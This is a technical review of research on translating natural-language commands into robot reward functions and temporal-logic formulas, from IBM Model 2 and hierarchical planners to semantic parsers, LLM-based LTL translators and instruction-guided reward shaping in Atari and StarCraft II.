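Token mⱼ produces the word eᵢ with translation probability t(eᵢ | mⱼ). The word in position i comes from the token in position j with alignment probability a(j | i), which also depends on the lengths of the two strings. Expectation-maximisation estimates both probabilities from examples.

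This gives the probability of a command given a task, and Bayes' rule converts it into the probability of each task given the command, which the robot needs. The home allows nine tasks: going to one of three rooms, or taking one of two chairs to one of three rooms. Before the robot hears a command, each kind of task gets half the probability, so each going task starts at 1/6 and each taking task at 1/12. The program multiplies each starting probability by the probability of the command given that task, summed over the constraints that could describe the task. The robot then plans for the most probable task. If the home had two identical yellow chairs, taking either one to the same room would be equally likely, because the command would not distinguish them.

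Model 2 has two advantages over counting words. First, it connects words to parts of a reward instead of to the whole reward. What it learns about "green" from "go to the green room" therefore also applies to "take the chair to the green room", even if nobody has demonstrated that combination. A model with a separate word list for every complete task would have to learn the new combination from scratch.

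The other advantage is that Model 2 takes word position into account. "Take the yellow chair to the blue room" and "take the blue chair to the yellow room" contain the same words, so a model that only counts words can't tell them apart. Suppose Model 2 has learned that the third word comes from the token for the object's colour with probability 0.8 and from the token for the room's colour with probability 0.2, with the reverse for the seventh word. Suppose also that each token produces its own colour word with probability 0.3 and the other one with probability 0.01. For the first command, each colour word then has a probability of 0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.01 = 0.242 under the correct task and 0.068 under the task with the colours swapped. Together, the two colour words are about 13 times as probable under the correct task.

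But word position is only a rough substitute for grammar. In "to the blue room take the yellow chair", "blue" is the third word and "yellow" the seventh, and the same probabilities favour the wrong task by 13 to 1. "Go with the star to green" could still be misinterpreted too. The word "star" counts against any task that involves no star, but "go" still counts against any task of moving a toy, and which word has the larger effect depends on the training data. Later groups replaced Model 2 with neural networks or with learned grammars.

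### Accuracy and transfer

MacGlashan's own program, *commandsToTasks* (published under the name jmacglashan), shows that the 2015 method did not need commands annotated with reward functions, although some later papers say it did. Each training example consists of a command, a lifted task with its constraints, and a weight. The weight is the probability that the task belongs to the command, and IRL computes it from the demonstration, so nobody has to mark the correct task. A person did have to write the list of possible lifted tasks, which may explain the confusion, but that list covers the whole environment and is the same for every command.

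According to the program's notes, users should expect Model 2 to be about 85% accurate on the commands from Mechanical Turk. The model was trained on these same commands, so its accuracy on new ones is probably lower. A fairer test is to train the model on all but one command and check whether it interprets the remaining one correctly. The program includes this test, but the notes give no result for it. MacGlashan usually spread the test over many computers because it took so long.

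MacGlashan and colleagues reported in 2015 that the trained model worked in environments it had not seen and on a robot whose actions differed from those in the training data. Some of this success follows from the design, because once the model has picked the right reward, the planner accounts for the layout and the robot's actions. The transfer therefore supports translating commands into rewards rather than action sequences, but it doesn't show that the model could interpret commands phrased in new ways.

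### Training by reward and punishment

Demonstrations are awkward if the trainer has to steer a robot by remote control. In the simulated home, MacGlashan and colleagues let the trainer give a command, watch the robot try, and reward or punish individual steps. The robot follows the policy for the most probable task. After each step, the program updates the probabilities of all the tasks, and the robot switches policies as soon as another task becomes the most probable. When the session ends, the final probabilities become weights for retraining Model 2, as IRL's scores do when there are demonstrations.

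The trainer's reward is only evidence about which task is meant, and it never enters the reward function that the robot plans with. The program assumes that the trainer misjudges a step with probability 0.1 and stays silent with probability 0.7. A reward is nine times as likely after a correct step (0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27) as after an incorrect one (0.1 × 0.3 = 0.03). Silence is equally likely in both cases, so it doesn't change the program's estimate of which task is meant.

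When a trainer punishes nearly every mistake but seldom praises, silence is evidence that a step was correct. If the trainer misjudges 10% of steps, and stays silent with probability 0.7 after judging a step correct and 0.05 after judging it incorrect, then silence follows a correct step with probability 0.635 and an incorrect one with probability 0.115. Each silent response therefore multiplies the odds of the current task, relative to a task for which that step would be wrong, by about 5.5.

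One of the researchers trained the agent with seven commands. Four were to go to rooms of different colours, and three were to take a blue chair, a purple bag and a yellow bag to various rooms. The test used a new layout with a purple chair and a blue bag, combinations the agent had not seen before. It interpreted all five test commands correctly. When the trainer repeated the experiment using only punishment, the agent got four right and corrected the fifth after one punishment.

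The learned translation probabilities were also sensible. The token for the agent being in a room produced "go" with probability 0.51, and the token for an object being in a room produced "take" with probability 0.33. However, the test conditions were very favorable to the system, because the trainer knew how it worked, ordered the lessons so that each taught one new distinction, and used the same few sentence patterns throughout.

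### What people had to supply

The program learned which words went with which parts of a reward, and its designers supplied almost everything else. They defined the classes of objects, their attributes and the propositional functions, and specified what each action does, which both IRL and planning require. In the versions with Model 2, they also wrote the lifted tasks. If they provided only "go to a room" and "take an object to a room", the robot could not learn "keep the bag away from the door", however many examples it saw.

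The program also started with no knowledge of English, so MacGlashan and colleagues suggested adding a dictionary to extend what the robot learned about "take" to synonyms such as "carry". They saw planning as a harder problem, because their agent computed a policy for every task that the command might mean. A home with ten movable objects and ten rooms has 110 possible tasks, and each takes longer to plan as the home gets bigger.

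## How can a robot handle both broad commands and detailed ones?

People switch quickly between broad and detailed instructions. *Accurately and Efficiently Interpreting Human-Robot Instructions of Varying Granularities* (Arumugam, Karamcheti and colleagues, 2017) cites an expert forklift operator who told a trainee to "grab a pallet", "make sure your forks are centered" and "tilt back a little bit" within thirty seconds. A household robot might likewise hear "take the block to the blue room" and then "go north a little bit".

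To obey the second command, the robot needs a model of the world that includes single steps. But with such a model, planning for the first command takes a lot of computation, because the planner has to search through long series of steps while keeping track of where everything is. In *Planning with Abstract Markov Decision Processes*, Gopalan, desJardins and colleagues (2017) describe a version of Cleanup World with four rooms and three movable objects. It has more than 900 million states, and the best plan for their test task took 48 steps. If only rooms mattered, there would be 4⁴ = 256 ways to distribute the robot and the three objects among them, but a planner that represents only rooms can't make the robot go north a little bit.

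### Planning from the top down

Gopalan and colleagues modeled the same world at several levels of detail, using a hierarchy of abstract MDPs. An abstract MDP is an MDP with an added function F that converts a detailed state into a simpler one, for example by replacing "column 3, row 7" with "the red room". Each of its actions is either a movement the robot can make directly or a subgoal, such as reaching a certain doorway. The subgoal is itself an abstract MDP, with a reward of 1 for reaching the doorway and 0 otherwise.

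Arumugam and colleagues used three levels for Cleanup World:

| Level | Position of the robot and objects | Actions | Example of a command |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine | Cell of the grid | One step north, south, east or west | "Turn and move one spot to the right" |
| Medium | Room or doorway | Move the robot or an object to an adjacent room or doorway | "Go to the door then go into the red room" |
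| Coarse | Room | Move the robot or an object to a connected room | "Bring the chair to the blue room" |

Suppose the robot is in the green room, the block is in the red room next door, and the blue room lies beyond that. The coarse plan has two subgoals, getting the robot to the red room and then getting the block to the blue room. For the first subgoal, the program makes a medium plan to go to the doorway and then into the red room. It then plans the single steps to the doorway. When the robot gets there, the program applies F to the new state and moves on to the next subgoal. It doesn't work out how to push the block until the robot has reached the red room, and it never plans routes to doorways that the task doesn't involve. Older hierarchical methods such as MAXQ work from the bottom up. They calculate the value of each subtask from individual steps, even if the subtask turns out to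 be useless.

Gopalan and colleagues measured planning effort in backups. Each backup recalculates the value of one state from the states that can follow it. With three rooms and three objects, the hierarchy completed nearly all tasks after about 5,000 backups, while an ordinary "flat" planner needed 320,000. With four rooms, the figures were 80,000 and 512,000. MAXQ failed to solve even a version with three rooms and one object after 8 million backups, though the other two planners solved it within 500. This comparison is somewhat unfair to MAXQ, which had to learn from experience, while the designers had given the hierarchy a model of what each subgoal would achieve.

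Plans made this way are not always the best. In a test with a simulated taxi, the passenger sometimes changed destination after getting in. The hierarchy treated driving to a destination as a single subgoal, so the taxi went all the way to the old destination before heading to the new one. It took 22.5 steps on average, compared with 19.8 under the flat planner.

The hierarchy is useful for language mainly because planning can start at any level. "Go north" needs only the bottom level, while "take the block to the blue room" can start at the top. The robot therefore has to infer both the reward and the right level from the command.

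### Choosing a level and a reward together

Arumugam and colleagues trained models to estimate the probability of every pair of level l and lifted reward function m, given the command c. The robot uses the most probable pair:

l̂, m̂ = argmax Pr(l, m | c)

Choosing the level first and then the reward could give a different answer from choosing the most probable pair of level and reward. Suppose the coarse level has a total probability of 0.55, split between two rewards with 0.30 and 0.25, and the medium level has 0.45, with 0.40 on a single reward. Choosing the level first would select the coarse level, but the most probable pair is at the medium level.

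For "take the block to the blue room", the best pair should be the coarse level and the reward "blockInRegion block0 roomIsBlue". A lookup table then replaces "roomIsBlue" with the room that is blue in this particular building, say room 1. The reward is now 1 if the block is in room 1 and 0 otherwise, and the planner starts at the coarse level. If the blue and green rooms swapped places, only the table would have to change. (A table is enough here because each room has its own colour. A building with two blue rooms would need something more sophisticated.)

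Some detailed commands had broad rewards. In the training data, "Go three down, four over, two up" belongs to the fine level, but the robot is rewarded for being in the green room. A robot with that reward plans its own route to the room and may ignore the steps the person dictated.

### How well the models understood people

The researchers showed workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk videos of ten tasks, all starting from the same layout, and asked for commands at one of the three levels. Some tasks had several parts, such as moving a chair from one room to another and then going to a third. The researchers removed fewer than 30 commands from people who had clearly misunderstood, which left 3,047: 1,309 fine, 872 medium and 866 coarse.

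They compared four models. IBM Model 2 translated commands into strings of tokens, as in MacGlashan's work, with the level built into the string. A bag-of-words network received the words of the command without their order. Two recurrent networks read the words in order. One of them had separate outputs for the level and for the rewards at each level, and the other had a single set of outputs, one for each pair of level and reward. The models trained on nine-tenths of the commands and interpreted the rest, with these results:

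| Model | Correct level | Correct reward |
|---|---|---|
| IBM Model 2 | 79.9% | 27.3% |
| Bag-of-words network | 93.5% | 36.1% |
| Recurrent, separate outputs | 95.7% | 80.1% |
| Recurrent, single set of outputs | 95.9% | 80.5% |

MacGlashan's much higher figure for Model 2 came from simpler commands that the model had already seen in training. Arumugam and colleagues also left out the earlier system's models of tasks and behaviour, which could have ruled out improbable rewards.

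The level was fairly easy to recognise from vocabulary alone, since even the bag-of-words network usually got it right. That network chose rewards poorly, and most of its trouble must have come from its design or training rather than from the missing word order, which the researchers blamed. In a longer paper, *Grounding Natural Language Instructions to Semantic Goal Representations for Abstraction and Generalization*, Arumugam, Karamcheti and colleagues (2017) gave the same unordered words to a linear support vector machine, an older and simpler kind of classifier, and it chose the right reward 72.9% of the time. The recurrent networks did about 8 percentage points better, and word order may account for that gap.

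To find out whether levels matter, the researchers trained the single-output recurrent network on one level's commands and tested it on commands from each of the three levels. They counted an answer as correct if it was the equivalent reward at the training level.

| Trained on | Tested on fine | Tested on medium | Tested on coarse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine | 77.7% | 28.1% | 23.3% |
| Medium | 32.8% | 83.0% | 74.7% |
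| Coarse | 14.2% | 58.6% | 87.9% |

Performance dropped most when a network trained on fine commands was tested on medium or coarse ones, or the reverse, because people who dictate steps use very different words from people who name rooms. Medium and coarse commands have more in common. The network trained on all three levels, which had to infer the level itself, did almost as well as networks trained on only one.

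Some mistakes came from ambiguous commands. When workers described pushing a chair to the green room only as a series of directions, without mentioning the chair, the network couldn't distinguish this from walking there. At the fine level, it classified 16.7% of the commands to go to the green room as commands to push something there. The robot in the videos faced south, and some workers called that direction "north" because it was straight ahead of the robot. The network classified 31% of "north" commands as "south", and more training data of the same kind wouldn't remove that ambiguity.

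### How quickly the robot responded

Arumugam and colleagues also measured the time from receiving a command to being ready to move, using the 2,634 commands that the best network had interpreted correctly. In the original grid, with about 16,000 states, the hierarchical planner was at least twice as fast as the flat planner in over half the cases. It was slower in 23%, always by less than two seconds, because setting up several small planning problems takes time.

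The benefit was much greater in a grid with 16 times as many states. The hierarchical system responded within one second on 90% of the tasks, while the flat planner took more than twenty seconds on half of them. The hierarchical system's response times hardly changed because a larger grid makes no difference to a planner that plans only over rooms.

The hierarchical planner also used a heuristic, a quick estimate of the remaining distance that guides the search. Without it, the hierarchical planner still outperformed the flat planner, but by much less in the larger grid. The flat planner had no heuristic because the distance to a single place is a poor guide to a task with several parts. Splitting the task into short trips makes the distance useful, so the benefits of the hierarchy and the heuristic are hard to separate.

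The researchers then connected the system to speech recognition and a Turtlebot, a small wheeled robot. It carried out spoken commands ranging from "go north" to "take the block to the green room" with no noticeable delay after the speech was transcribed. The speaker was an expert user, so the demonstration is better evidence of the system's speed than of how well it would understand a new user.

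### Commands that name actions

Writing a separate reward for every possible series of steps, such as "take three steps to the left", soon becomes impractical. In *A Tale of Two DRAGGNs*, Karamcheti, Williams and colleagues (2017) therefore let the network choose between a reward and a direct instruction. DRAGGN stands for Deep Recurrent Action/Goal Grounding Network. It translates a command into a function and an argument:

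| Command | Function | Argument | What happens next |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Go to the red room" | agentInRoom | roomIsRed | The planner finds a route |
| "Put the block in the green room" | blockInRoom | roomIsGreen | The planner finds a route |
| "Go up three spaces" | goUp | 3 | The robot takes three steps |

Predicting the two parts separately also addresses a weakness of the earlier recurrent networks. Unlike Model 2, they treated every complete reward as a separate category, so they could never output a combination that was missing from the training data. With four directions and five numbers of steps, such a network needs 20 categories and examples of each. A network that predicts the direction and the number separately needs only nine categories, and can in principle predict "up four" after training on examples of "up three" and "down four".

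Karamcheti and colleagues built two versions. The joint version reads the command once and uses the resulting vector to predict both parts. The independent version has two separate networks, each with its own word vectors. In their longer paper, Arumugam and colleagues tested both on more data, including combinations of function and argument that were absent from training:

| Model | Actions, seen | Goals, seen | Actions, unseen | Goals, unseen |
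|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier recurrent network | 95.7% | 84.4% | 0% | 0% |
| Joint DRAGGN | 96.3% | 84.5% | 21.1% | 2.4% |
| Independent DRAGGN | 97.1% | 81.0% | 97.0% | 19.1% |

The earlier network was bound to score zero on unseen combinations, so comparing the two DRAGGN versions is more informative. In the joint version, the shared vector must represent both parts, which biases the network towards pairs it has seen together. The independent version can learn that "up" determines the direction and "four" the number, whatever the other word is.

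Goals are harder because their parts don't match separate words as closely. "Go to the red room" and "Go from the red room to the blue room" both mention red, but only the first has the red room as its goal, so the network has to use the rest of the sentence to choose the right colour. It also had just ten combinations of goal and argument to learn from, and its score on unseen goals varied a lot between training runs (standard deviation 12.6 percentage points). The near-perfect result for actions therefore shows that a network can recombine parts when separate words determine them, but not that it can interpret new goals in general.

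### What the hierarchy costs

Besides everything MacGlashan's system required, people had to design the levels, the subgoals, the function F and a model of each subgoal's results. They also had to foresee failures, because the planner cannot backtrack and assumes it can achieve every subgoal it selects. If a door might be locked, for example, they have to represent that possibility at the higher levels too.

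Looking back on this work in his thesis, *Learning to Ground Natural Language Instructions to Plans*, Gopalan (2019) wrote that it is easy to specify such abstractions by hand in small domains but impossible to do so for every task. The classifiers are similarly limited, because every possible reward must be listed in advance and adding one requires training a new classifier. In a later experiment, Gopalan used a program to find subgoals automatically in 75 demonstrations of a robot driving through corridors. The program grouped the laser readings at the end of each movement into categories such as "end of the corridor", and a network learned to translate sentences into series of these categories. The translations were right about 76% of the time, compared with 20% for random choice. One problem was that the program had formed two categories for a completed left turn, because five of the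 ten left-turn examples ended in a short corridor and five in an open one.

The 2017 systems also assumed that each command belongs to a single level. Some workers mixed levels against their instructions, and people often do so in ordinary speech, as in "go to the kitchen and take a few steps to your left". The DRAGGN models could not handle "Go up three steps, then down two steps, then left five steps" unless somebody first split it into three commands. Karamcheti and colleagues gave the harder example of "go to the blue room, but avoid going through the red hallway". This command names a goal, but a reward for reaching the blue room would be the same whichever way the robot went.

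## How can a grammar build rewards for complex commands?

A robot that chooses its reward from a fixed list may have no correct reward for the command "go to the room that the block is in". If the block is in the blue room, the closest entry may be "the robot is in the blue room", which becomes wrong if somebody moves the block to another room. The designers could add an entry for the room with the block, but the list grows quickly as they add such descriptions. Suppose people have 12 simple ways to describe an object ("chair", "red chair") and 4 ways to describe a room ("green room", "largest room"). Commands to take an object to a room then need 48 rewards. Phrases like "the room that the red chair is in" bring the number of room descriptions to 16 and the number of rewards to 192. If people can also add any of these room descriptions to an object, as in "the chair in the largest room",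 the list needs 3,264 rewards. No finite list can cover every command, because each description can contain another.

A semantic parser avoids the list by building each reward out of the meanings of the words.

### From words to a reward

Combinatory categorial grammar, or CCG, gives each word or short phrase a meaning and a category, which specifies what the word can combine with. N stands for a noun, NP for a noun phrase and S for a sentence. A word of category A/B becomes an A when it combines with a B on its right, and a word of category A\B needs the B on its left. Many meanings are functions. For example, λx.room(x) takes an object x and returns true if x is a room. "Go to the green room" needs four entries:

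| Words | Category | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| go to | S/NP | λx.in(robot, x) |
| the | NP/N | λf.the(f) |
| green | N/N | λf.λx.green(x) ∧ f(x) |
| room | N | λx.room(x) |

"Green" needs a noun on its right and finds "room". Applying the meaning of "green" to that of "room" gives λx.green(x) ∧ room(x), which is true of anything that is both green and a room. "The" turns this into a noun phrase that picks out the object fitting the description. "Go to" takes the noun phrase and completes the sentence:

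in(robot, the(λx.green(x) ∧ room(x)))

This expression is true or false in any state, so it can serve as a goal-state reward, which is 1 where the expression is true and 0 elsewhere.

In the longer command, "the block is in" is a sentence that lacks its last noun phrase. CCG has additional rules for assembling such fragments, and this one gets the category S/NP and the meaning λx.in(the(λy.block(y)), x). The word "that" takes the fragment on its right and the noun on its left, and joins their meanings with "and". The remaining steps are the same as before, and the result is

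in(robot, the(λx.room(x) ∧ in(the(λy.block(y)), x)))

Nobody had to list this reward in advance.

A sentence often has several derivations, for instance because "go to" means "be in" for a room and "be near" for a block. The parser therefore gives weights to features of each derivation, such as the entries it uses, and returns the derivation with the highest total. *Learning to Map Sentences to Logical Form* (Zettlemoyer and Collins, 2005) showed how to learn both the entries and the weights from sentences paired with logical expressions. On questions to a geography database, over 95% of the expressions the parser returned were correct, and it found the correct one for 79% of the questions. In *Learning to Parse Natural Language Commands to a Robot Control System* (2012), Matuszek, Herbst and colleagues trained a similar parser on 418 route instructions. It produced a program of movements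 rather than a reward, with loops such as "move forward until you reach a junction". In both projects, somebody had to write a formal expression for every training sentence.

### A check in place of annotation

Williams, Gopalan and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Parse Natural Language to Grounded Reward Functions with Weak Supervision*, removed the need for those expressions. They used a three-room Cleanup World and treated nouns and adjectives as in the example above. The relations "in", "near", "to the left of" and "to the right of" are functions of two objects. A comparator such as "the biggest" returns the largest object that fits a description.

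"The" also searches for an object that fits, using the state in which the robot receives the command. This timing matters for "take the block to the room that the chair is in". If the program looked for that room at the end of the task, the robot could fulfil the command by bringing the chair to the block.

Each training command came with pairs of states, one from before and one from after somebody had carried out the task. The program accepts a candidate expression y if, for every pair,

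y(state before) = false and y(state after) = true

An expression that is always true fails the first half of this test. A goal-state reward depends only on the state the robot reaches, so the program doesn't need to plan a route. Earlier CCG systems for navigation had to compute a plan for each candidate and compare that plan with a demonstration.

A wrong expression can also be false before the task and true after it. In an earlier workshop paper with the same title, Williams, Rhee and colleagues (2017) gave the example of a robot that moves next to a red chair in a red room. Both "near the red chair" and "in the red room" change from false to true. Showing the same task in several layouts helps rule out the wrong expression. If it has a one-in-three chance of fitting each layout, it has about a 1 in 27 chance of fitting three.

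For the 2018 study, workers on Mechanical Turk saw three pairs of pictures and wrote one command that would fit all three. They wrote 2,211 commands for 23 tasks. The researchers removed 174 that were vague or wrong, many of them apparently from people who had looked at only the first pair, and kept 2,037. They measured success by F1, which combines the share of returned expressions that are correct with the share of commands that receive a correct one:

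| Commands | Pairs per training command | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| All | 3 | 0.64 |
| Pruned | 3 | 0.82 |
| Pruned | 2 | 0.75 |
| Pruned | 1 | 0.71 |

The test used the same before-and-after check, so a wrong expression that happened to fit the test pictures counted as correct. The 0.82 may therefore be somewhat too high.

Avoiding planning made training hundreds of times faster. On 50 training commands, the new method took 87 seconds, while a version that planned for each candidate took 6.7 hours, or 13.2 hours when it looked further ahead. Their F1 scores on 20 test commands were 0.72 and 0.67, a difference that means little with so few commands.

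The parser often confused "in" and "near", because people say "go to" for both. The researchers added features that record which functions occur together, so that the parser could learn that a robot can't be inside a block. With these features, the robot still did the right thing when given commands like "go to the room that the chair is in", but the parser no longer represented the literal meaning of the sentence.

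### What the parser knew beforehand

Williams and colleagues also trained a parser for a real Turtlebot on six sentences, each with one pair of states. The sentences covered two tasks: going to the green room and moving next to the block. The robot then carried out both tasks and obeyed "go to the blue room", which was not among the training tasks.

However, the researchers had given the parser a seed lexicon, a starting dictionary that already linked "blue", "green" and "red" to the matching colour tests. The parser had to learn only that these words act as adjectives. In the main experiment, the seed lexicon gave the meanings of nouns, adjectives, comparators and phrases such as "move to". To learn a new word, the program tried meanings from this lexicon and discarded combinations that failed the check. It could learn new wordings only for meanings that someone had already programmed, for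 example that "stand in" means the same as "go to".

Even a correct expression can leave out something the speaker takes for granted. When the researchers told the robot to get to the right of the block, they expected it to drive around the block. Instead, the planner had the robot push the block aside until the robot was on the block's right, because this was quicker.

### Commands about the whole route

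Neither a goal-state reward nor the before-and-after check depends on the route, so neither can represent "go to the blue room but avoid the red room". Gopalan gives the household example "bring me the tea without spilling".

Linear temporal logic, or LTL, can express such conditions. It adds operators for time to "and" (∧), "or" (∨) and "not" (¬). ◇p means that p is true at some point, □p means that p is always true, and p U q means that p stays true until q becomes true. If B stands for being in the blue room and R for being in the red room, the command becomes

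◇B ∧ □¬R

The order of the symbols matters. ¬□R says only that the robot is not in the red room all the time, and a robot that drives straight through satisfies that. (The examples printed in the 2018 paper discussed next contain this very mistake.)

An ordinary reward function can't implement the formula because it depends only on the current step. If two robots step into the blue room through the same door, it must give both the same reward, even if one of them has been in the red room. Adding memory to the state solves this. Here one bit is enough, which switches from 0 to 1 when the robot enters the red room. If the task ends when the robot reaches the blue room, the reward is 1 for arriving there with the bit at 0, and 0 otherwise. The reward now depends on the robot's history, but only through the enlarged state, so standard planning and learning algorithms still work. However, the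 extra bit doubles the number of states, and longer formulas need more memory.

Gopalan, Arumugam and colleagues (2018), in *Sequence-to-Sequence Language Grounding of Non-Markovian Task Specifications*, used geometric LTL, a variant of LTL in which each operator applies only for a random length of time. A program converts the formula into a small MDP and combines it with the environment's MDP. The time limit keeps planning manageable but weakens prohibitions. In a simulation, an agent had to put every block except the red ones into a bin. At first it left the red blocks alone, but after about five to ten blocks had appeared, it started picking up the red ones.

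The group trained recurrent networks to translate commands into formulas, using English sentences paired with formulas. They collected 501 commands for Cleanup World, added 356 from Arumugam's earlier data, and created more by swapping colour words, which gave 3,382 commands and 39 different formulas. The best network translated 93.5% of the original commands and 95.5% of the expanded set exactly right. The second figure may be too high, since variants of one sentence could land in both the training and the test data. The network did much worse on formulas that were missing from training. It also occasionally swapped the two rooms, avoiding the destination and heading for the forbidden room, which would matter in a house.

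Planning for such formulas can be slow. *Planning with State Abstractions for Non-Markovian Task Specifications* (Oh, Patel and colleagues, 2019) combined temporal logic with several levels of abstraction. Its planner was faster than a flat one on over 95% of tasks.

### Learning formulas from behaviour

Few people can write LTL, so two groups tried to learn how to translate commands into it from examples of somebody following the commands. In *Grounding Language to Non-Markovian Tasks with No Supervision of Task Specifications*, Patel, Pavlick and Tellex (2020) let a network propose formulas and checked each against the demonstrated route. A program goes through the route step by step and removes the parts of the formula that have been achieved. For example, "eventually the bank, and after that the park" becomes "eventually the park" once the route reaches the bank. The network receives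 a training reward of 1 if the route satisfies the formula and 0 otherwise.

The group tested this on maps of ten US cities. Workers saw two routes and described one in a way that ruled out the other. In every city, the system reached the right destination more often than a network that predicted only the final landmark, and its routes were closer to the intended ones. Its accuracy averaged 76.9% across environments. On SAIL, an older set of route instructions with little language about time, it reached the right place for 66.9% of single sentences, compared with 71.1% for the best earlier system.

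This training reward shares a weakness with the before-and-after check, since wrong candidates can pass: a vague formula such as "eventually the park" also fits the route. Wang, Ross and colleagues (2020), in *Learning a natural-language to LTL executable semantic parser for grounded robotics*, addressed it with a planner that they had trained beforehand to carry out formulas. The planner estimates how likely the observed behaviour would be if the formula were the real instruction. A long detour is an unlikely response to a simple instruction, so a formula that leaves the detour unexplained scores poorly. Each command came with three demonstrations. On sentences generated by a program, for which the correct formulas were known, the results were:

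| Training data | Formula fits all three demonstrations | Planner succeeds with the formula | Formula exactly right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commands with correct formulas | 94.7% | 36.7% | 91.3% |
| Commands with demonstrations | 83.3% | 41.3% | 8.7% |

The planner often failed even with correct formulas, so its low scores are weak evidence about the quality of the translation. The last column is a better measure. Many different formulas fit the same three demonstrations, and the parser usually chose a wrong one. On sentences people wrote, 79% of the parser's formulas fit the demonstrations, and the planner succeeded in 43% of the environments.

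Wang and colleagues left "not" out of their logic because people rarely used it when describing what a robot did, so their system could not express "avoid the red room". Gopalan's group had similarly found that workers who were supposed to tell the robot which room to avoid often named the rooms it should go through instead.

### Translators built on language models

Later systems still translate commands into logic, but they use pretrained language models to do it. *Grounding Complex Natural Language Commands for Temporal Tasks in Unseen Environments* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2023) describes Lang2LTL, which first finds the phrases that refer to places and matches them to entries on a map. It replaces these phrases with letters, so that a second model only has to translate "Go to A, but only after visiting B" into ◇A ∧ (¬A U B). The system was right 81.8% of the time in 21 cities from which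 it had no training data. On the Cleanup World commands from 2018, it scored 78.3% without training on them, compared with 95.5% for the small network that had trained on them. In a test with a walking robot, it handled 52 commands correctly, while a method in which a language model wrote the robot's program handled 23. Formulas with an unfamiliar structure remained difficult.

Some newer models still have trouble translating commands into complex formulas. *End-to-End Abstraction-Based Control with LLM-Enhanced NL-to-LTL Translation* (2026) found that models given no examples in the prompt succeed less often as formulas get larger and more deeply nested. In *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (2026), current models given a few examples came close to perfect on most of the written requirements but kept failing on a few, including a rule that the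 user who starts a call may talk while all others may only listen.

Other researchers limit what the model can output. *Grammar-Forced Translation of Natural Language to Temporal Logic using LLMs* (English, Simon and colleagues, 2025) allows only the symbols that the logic's grammar permits at each point, which raised accuracy by 5.5% on average, and by 14.1% on unfamiliar kinds of data. *Efficient Natural Language to Temporal Logic Translation for Real-Time Physical AI* (Schön, Banse and colleagues, 2026) replaces text generation with multiple-choice questions, such as whether the command names a place to avoid and which place that is. Its translator matches or beats the best language models that run on local hardware, using as little as a tenth of the time and energy. For nested formulas that no fixed set of questions covers, a second version chooses the symbols level by level from the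 outside in, so a mistake at an outer level carries over to everything inside it.

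## How did written instructions provide extra rewards in Atari games?

A video game already has a score that can serve as a reward, unlike a household robot, which has no reward until somebody translates a command into one. Researchers could therefore keep the game's score and use written instructions to add a bonus to it. They usually tested this on Montezuma's Revenge, a 1980s Atari 2600 game in which an explorer called Panama Joe searches an underground temple for treasure.

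The first points come from picking up a key. To reach it, Joe has to climb down a ladder, jump to a rope, cross to the right, climb down another ladder, run left past a rolling skull and climb up a third ladder. He dies if he touches the skull or falls off a platform, and he earns no points on the way. Lintunen and Machado (2026), in *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options*, say that reaching the key takes about 70 decisions. If half of the possible actions were acceptable at each decision, an agent acting at random would get there about once in 10²¹ attempts. The first level has 24 rooms, and a player has to visit at least 15 of them.

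### Crossing instructions off a list

Kaplan, Sauer and Sosa (2017), in *Beating Atari with Natural Language Guided Reinforcement Learning*, trained A3C, then one of the strongest learning algorithms for Atari games, on more than 200 million frames of Montezuma's Revenge, and it scored 0. They also gave an agent a list of English instructions and a small reward each time it completed the next instruction. The list for the first room begins "Climb down the ladder", "Jump to the rope" and "Go to the right side of the room". "Get the key" is the ninth item, so the agent could earn eight extra rewards before its first points.

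Kaplan and colleagues trained a network with two halves to decide when the agent has completed an instruction. One half converts a pair of successive frames into a vector of ten numbers, and the other uses a recurrent encoder to convert the instruction into another. The network multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds up the results to get their dot product. If it is positive, the program counts the instruction as completed, gives the agent the reward and moves on to the next instruction. The researchers chose the dot product over a measure that ignores the vectors' lengths because several instructions can be true of the same frames. For example, Joe may be both on the left side of the room and at the bottom of it, and a match with one description shouldn't lower the score for the other.

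To get training data, the researchers played through the game several times and wrote a program that recognised objects on the screen by their shapes. The program worked out which of 18 commands each series of frames fulfilled. This produced 15,000 frames for training, and a separate playthrough provided 3,000 for validation. When they removed the second room from the training data, the network still recognised completed commands there, where ladders and ropes look much the same as in other rooms.

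After 10 million frames of play, the agent scored 500, while the best other method the paper lists for that amount of training scored 76. After 60 million frames it reached 3,500, against 2,500 for the top entry on a public leaderboard. Kaplan and colleagues acknowledged that the comparison was uneven because only their agent received instructions. Those instructions amounted to a 60-step walkthrough of eight rooms in order. An agent with no instructions but a bonus for novelty had already reached 6,600 in its best run, using 100 million frames. Methods that use no language have since scored far higher. In *Decoupling Exploration and Policy Optimization*, Mhammedi and Cohan (2026) averaged 196,312 points with a search that can reset the game to earlier states during training.

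It is also unclear how much of the gain came from language. In a preliminary experiment, Kaplan and colleagues rewarded the agent for reaching hand-picked locations in the first room, without using any words. The agent averaged 400 points and regularly got out of the room. Most of the early benefit may therefore come from simply having intermediate goals. Using words made it convenient to write new lists, since a person could combine the same 18 commands for other rooms.

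In another preliminary experiment, such a bonus helped early in training but not by the end. In Breakout, where the player bounces a ball off a paddle to break bricks, the researchers rewarded an agent for keeping the paddle under the ball and penalised it for losing a life. Early in training it scored more than three times as much as an ordinary agent, but the ordinary agent eventually overtook it. The researchers pointed out that the ball eventually moves faster than the paddle, which makes staying under it a less effective strategy. They also noted that Breakout already gives points for every broken brick, so a bonus has less room to help.

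### The same method in StarCraft II

In *A Narration-based Reward Shaping Approach using Grounded Natural Language Commands* (2019), Waytowich, Barton and colleagues extended Kaplan's method to a small task from the strategy game StarCraft II. The agent has to produce as many marines (soldiers) as it can in a limited time. It gets a reward only for each finished marine, but first has to build a supply depot and a barracks. The researchers divided the job into five commands, from "select a worker unit" to "train a marine unit", and called this sequence a narration.

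Their network also converts commands and game states into vectors, this time with 256 numbers each. It counts a command as fulfilled when the distance between the two vectors falls below a threshold. The group had described its training in *Grounding Natural Language Commands to StarCraft II Game States* (Waytowich, Barton and colleagues, 2019). An agent played at random while hand-written rules labelled the states it reached. For "build a supply depot", the rule checked whether the number of depot pixels on the screen had increased. The researchers collected 10,000 states for each command, paired them with right and wrong commands, and added 50,000 states that matched no command. The trained network was correct on about 80% of the test data.

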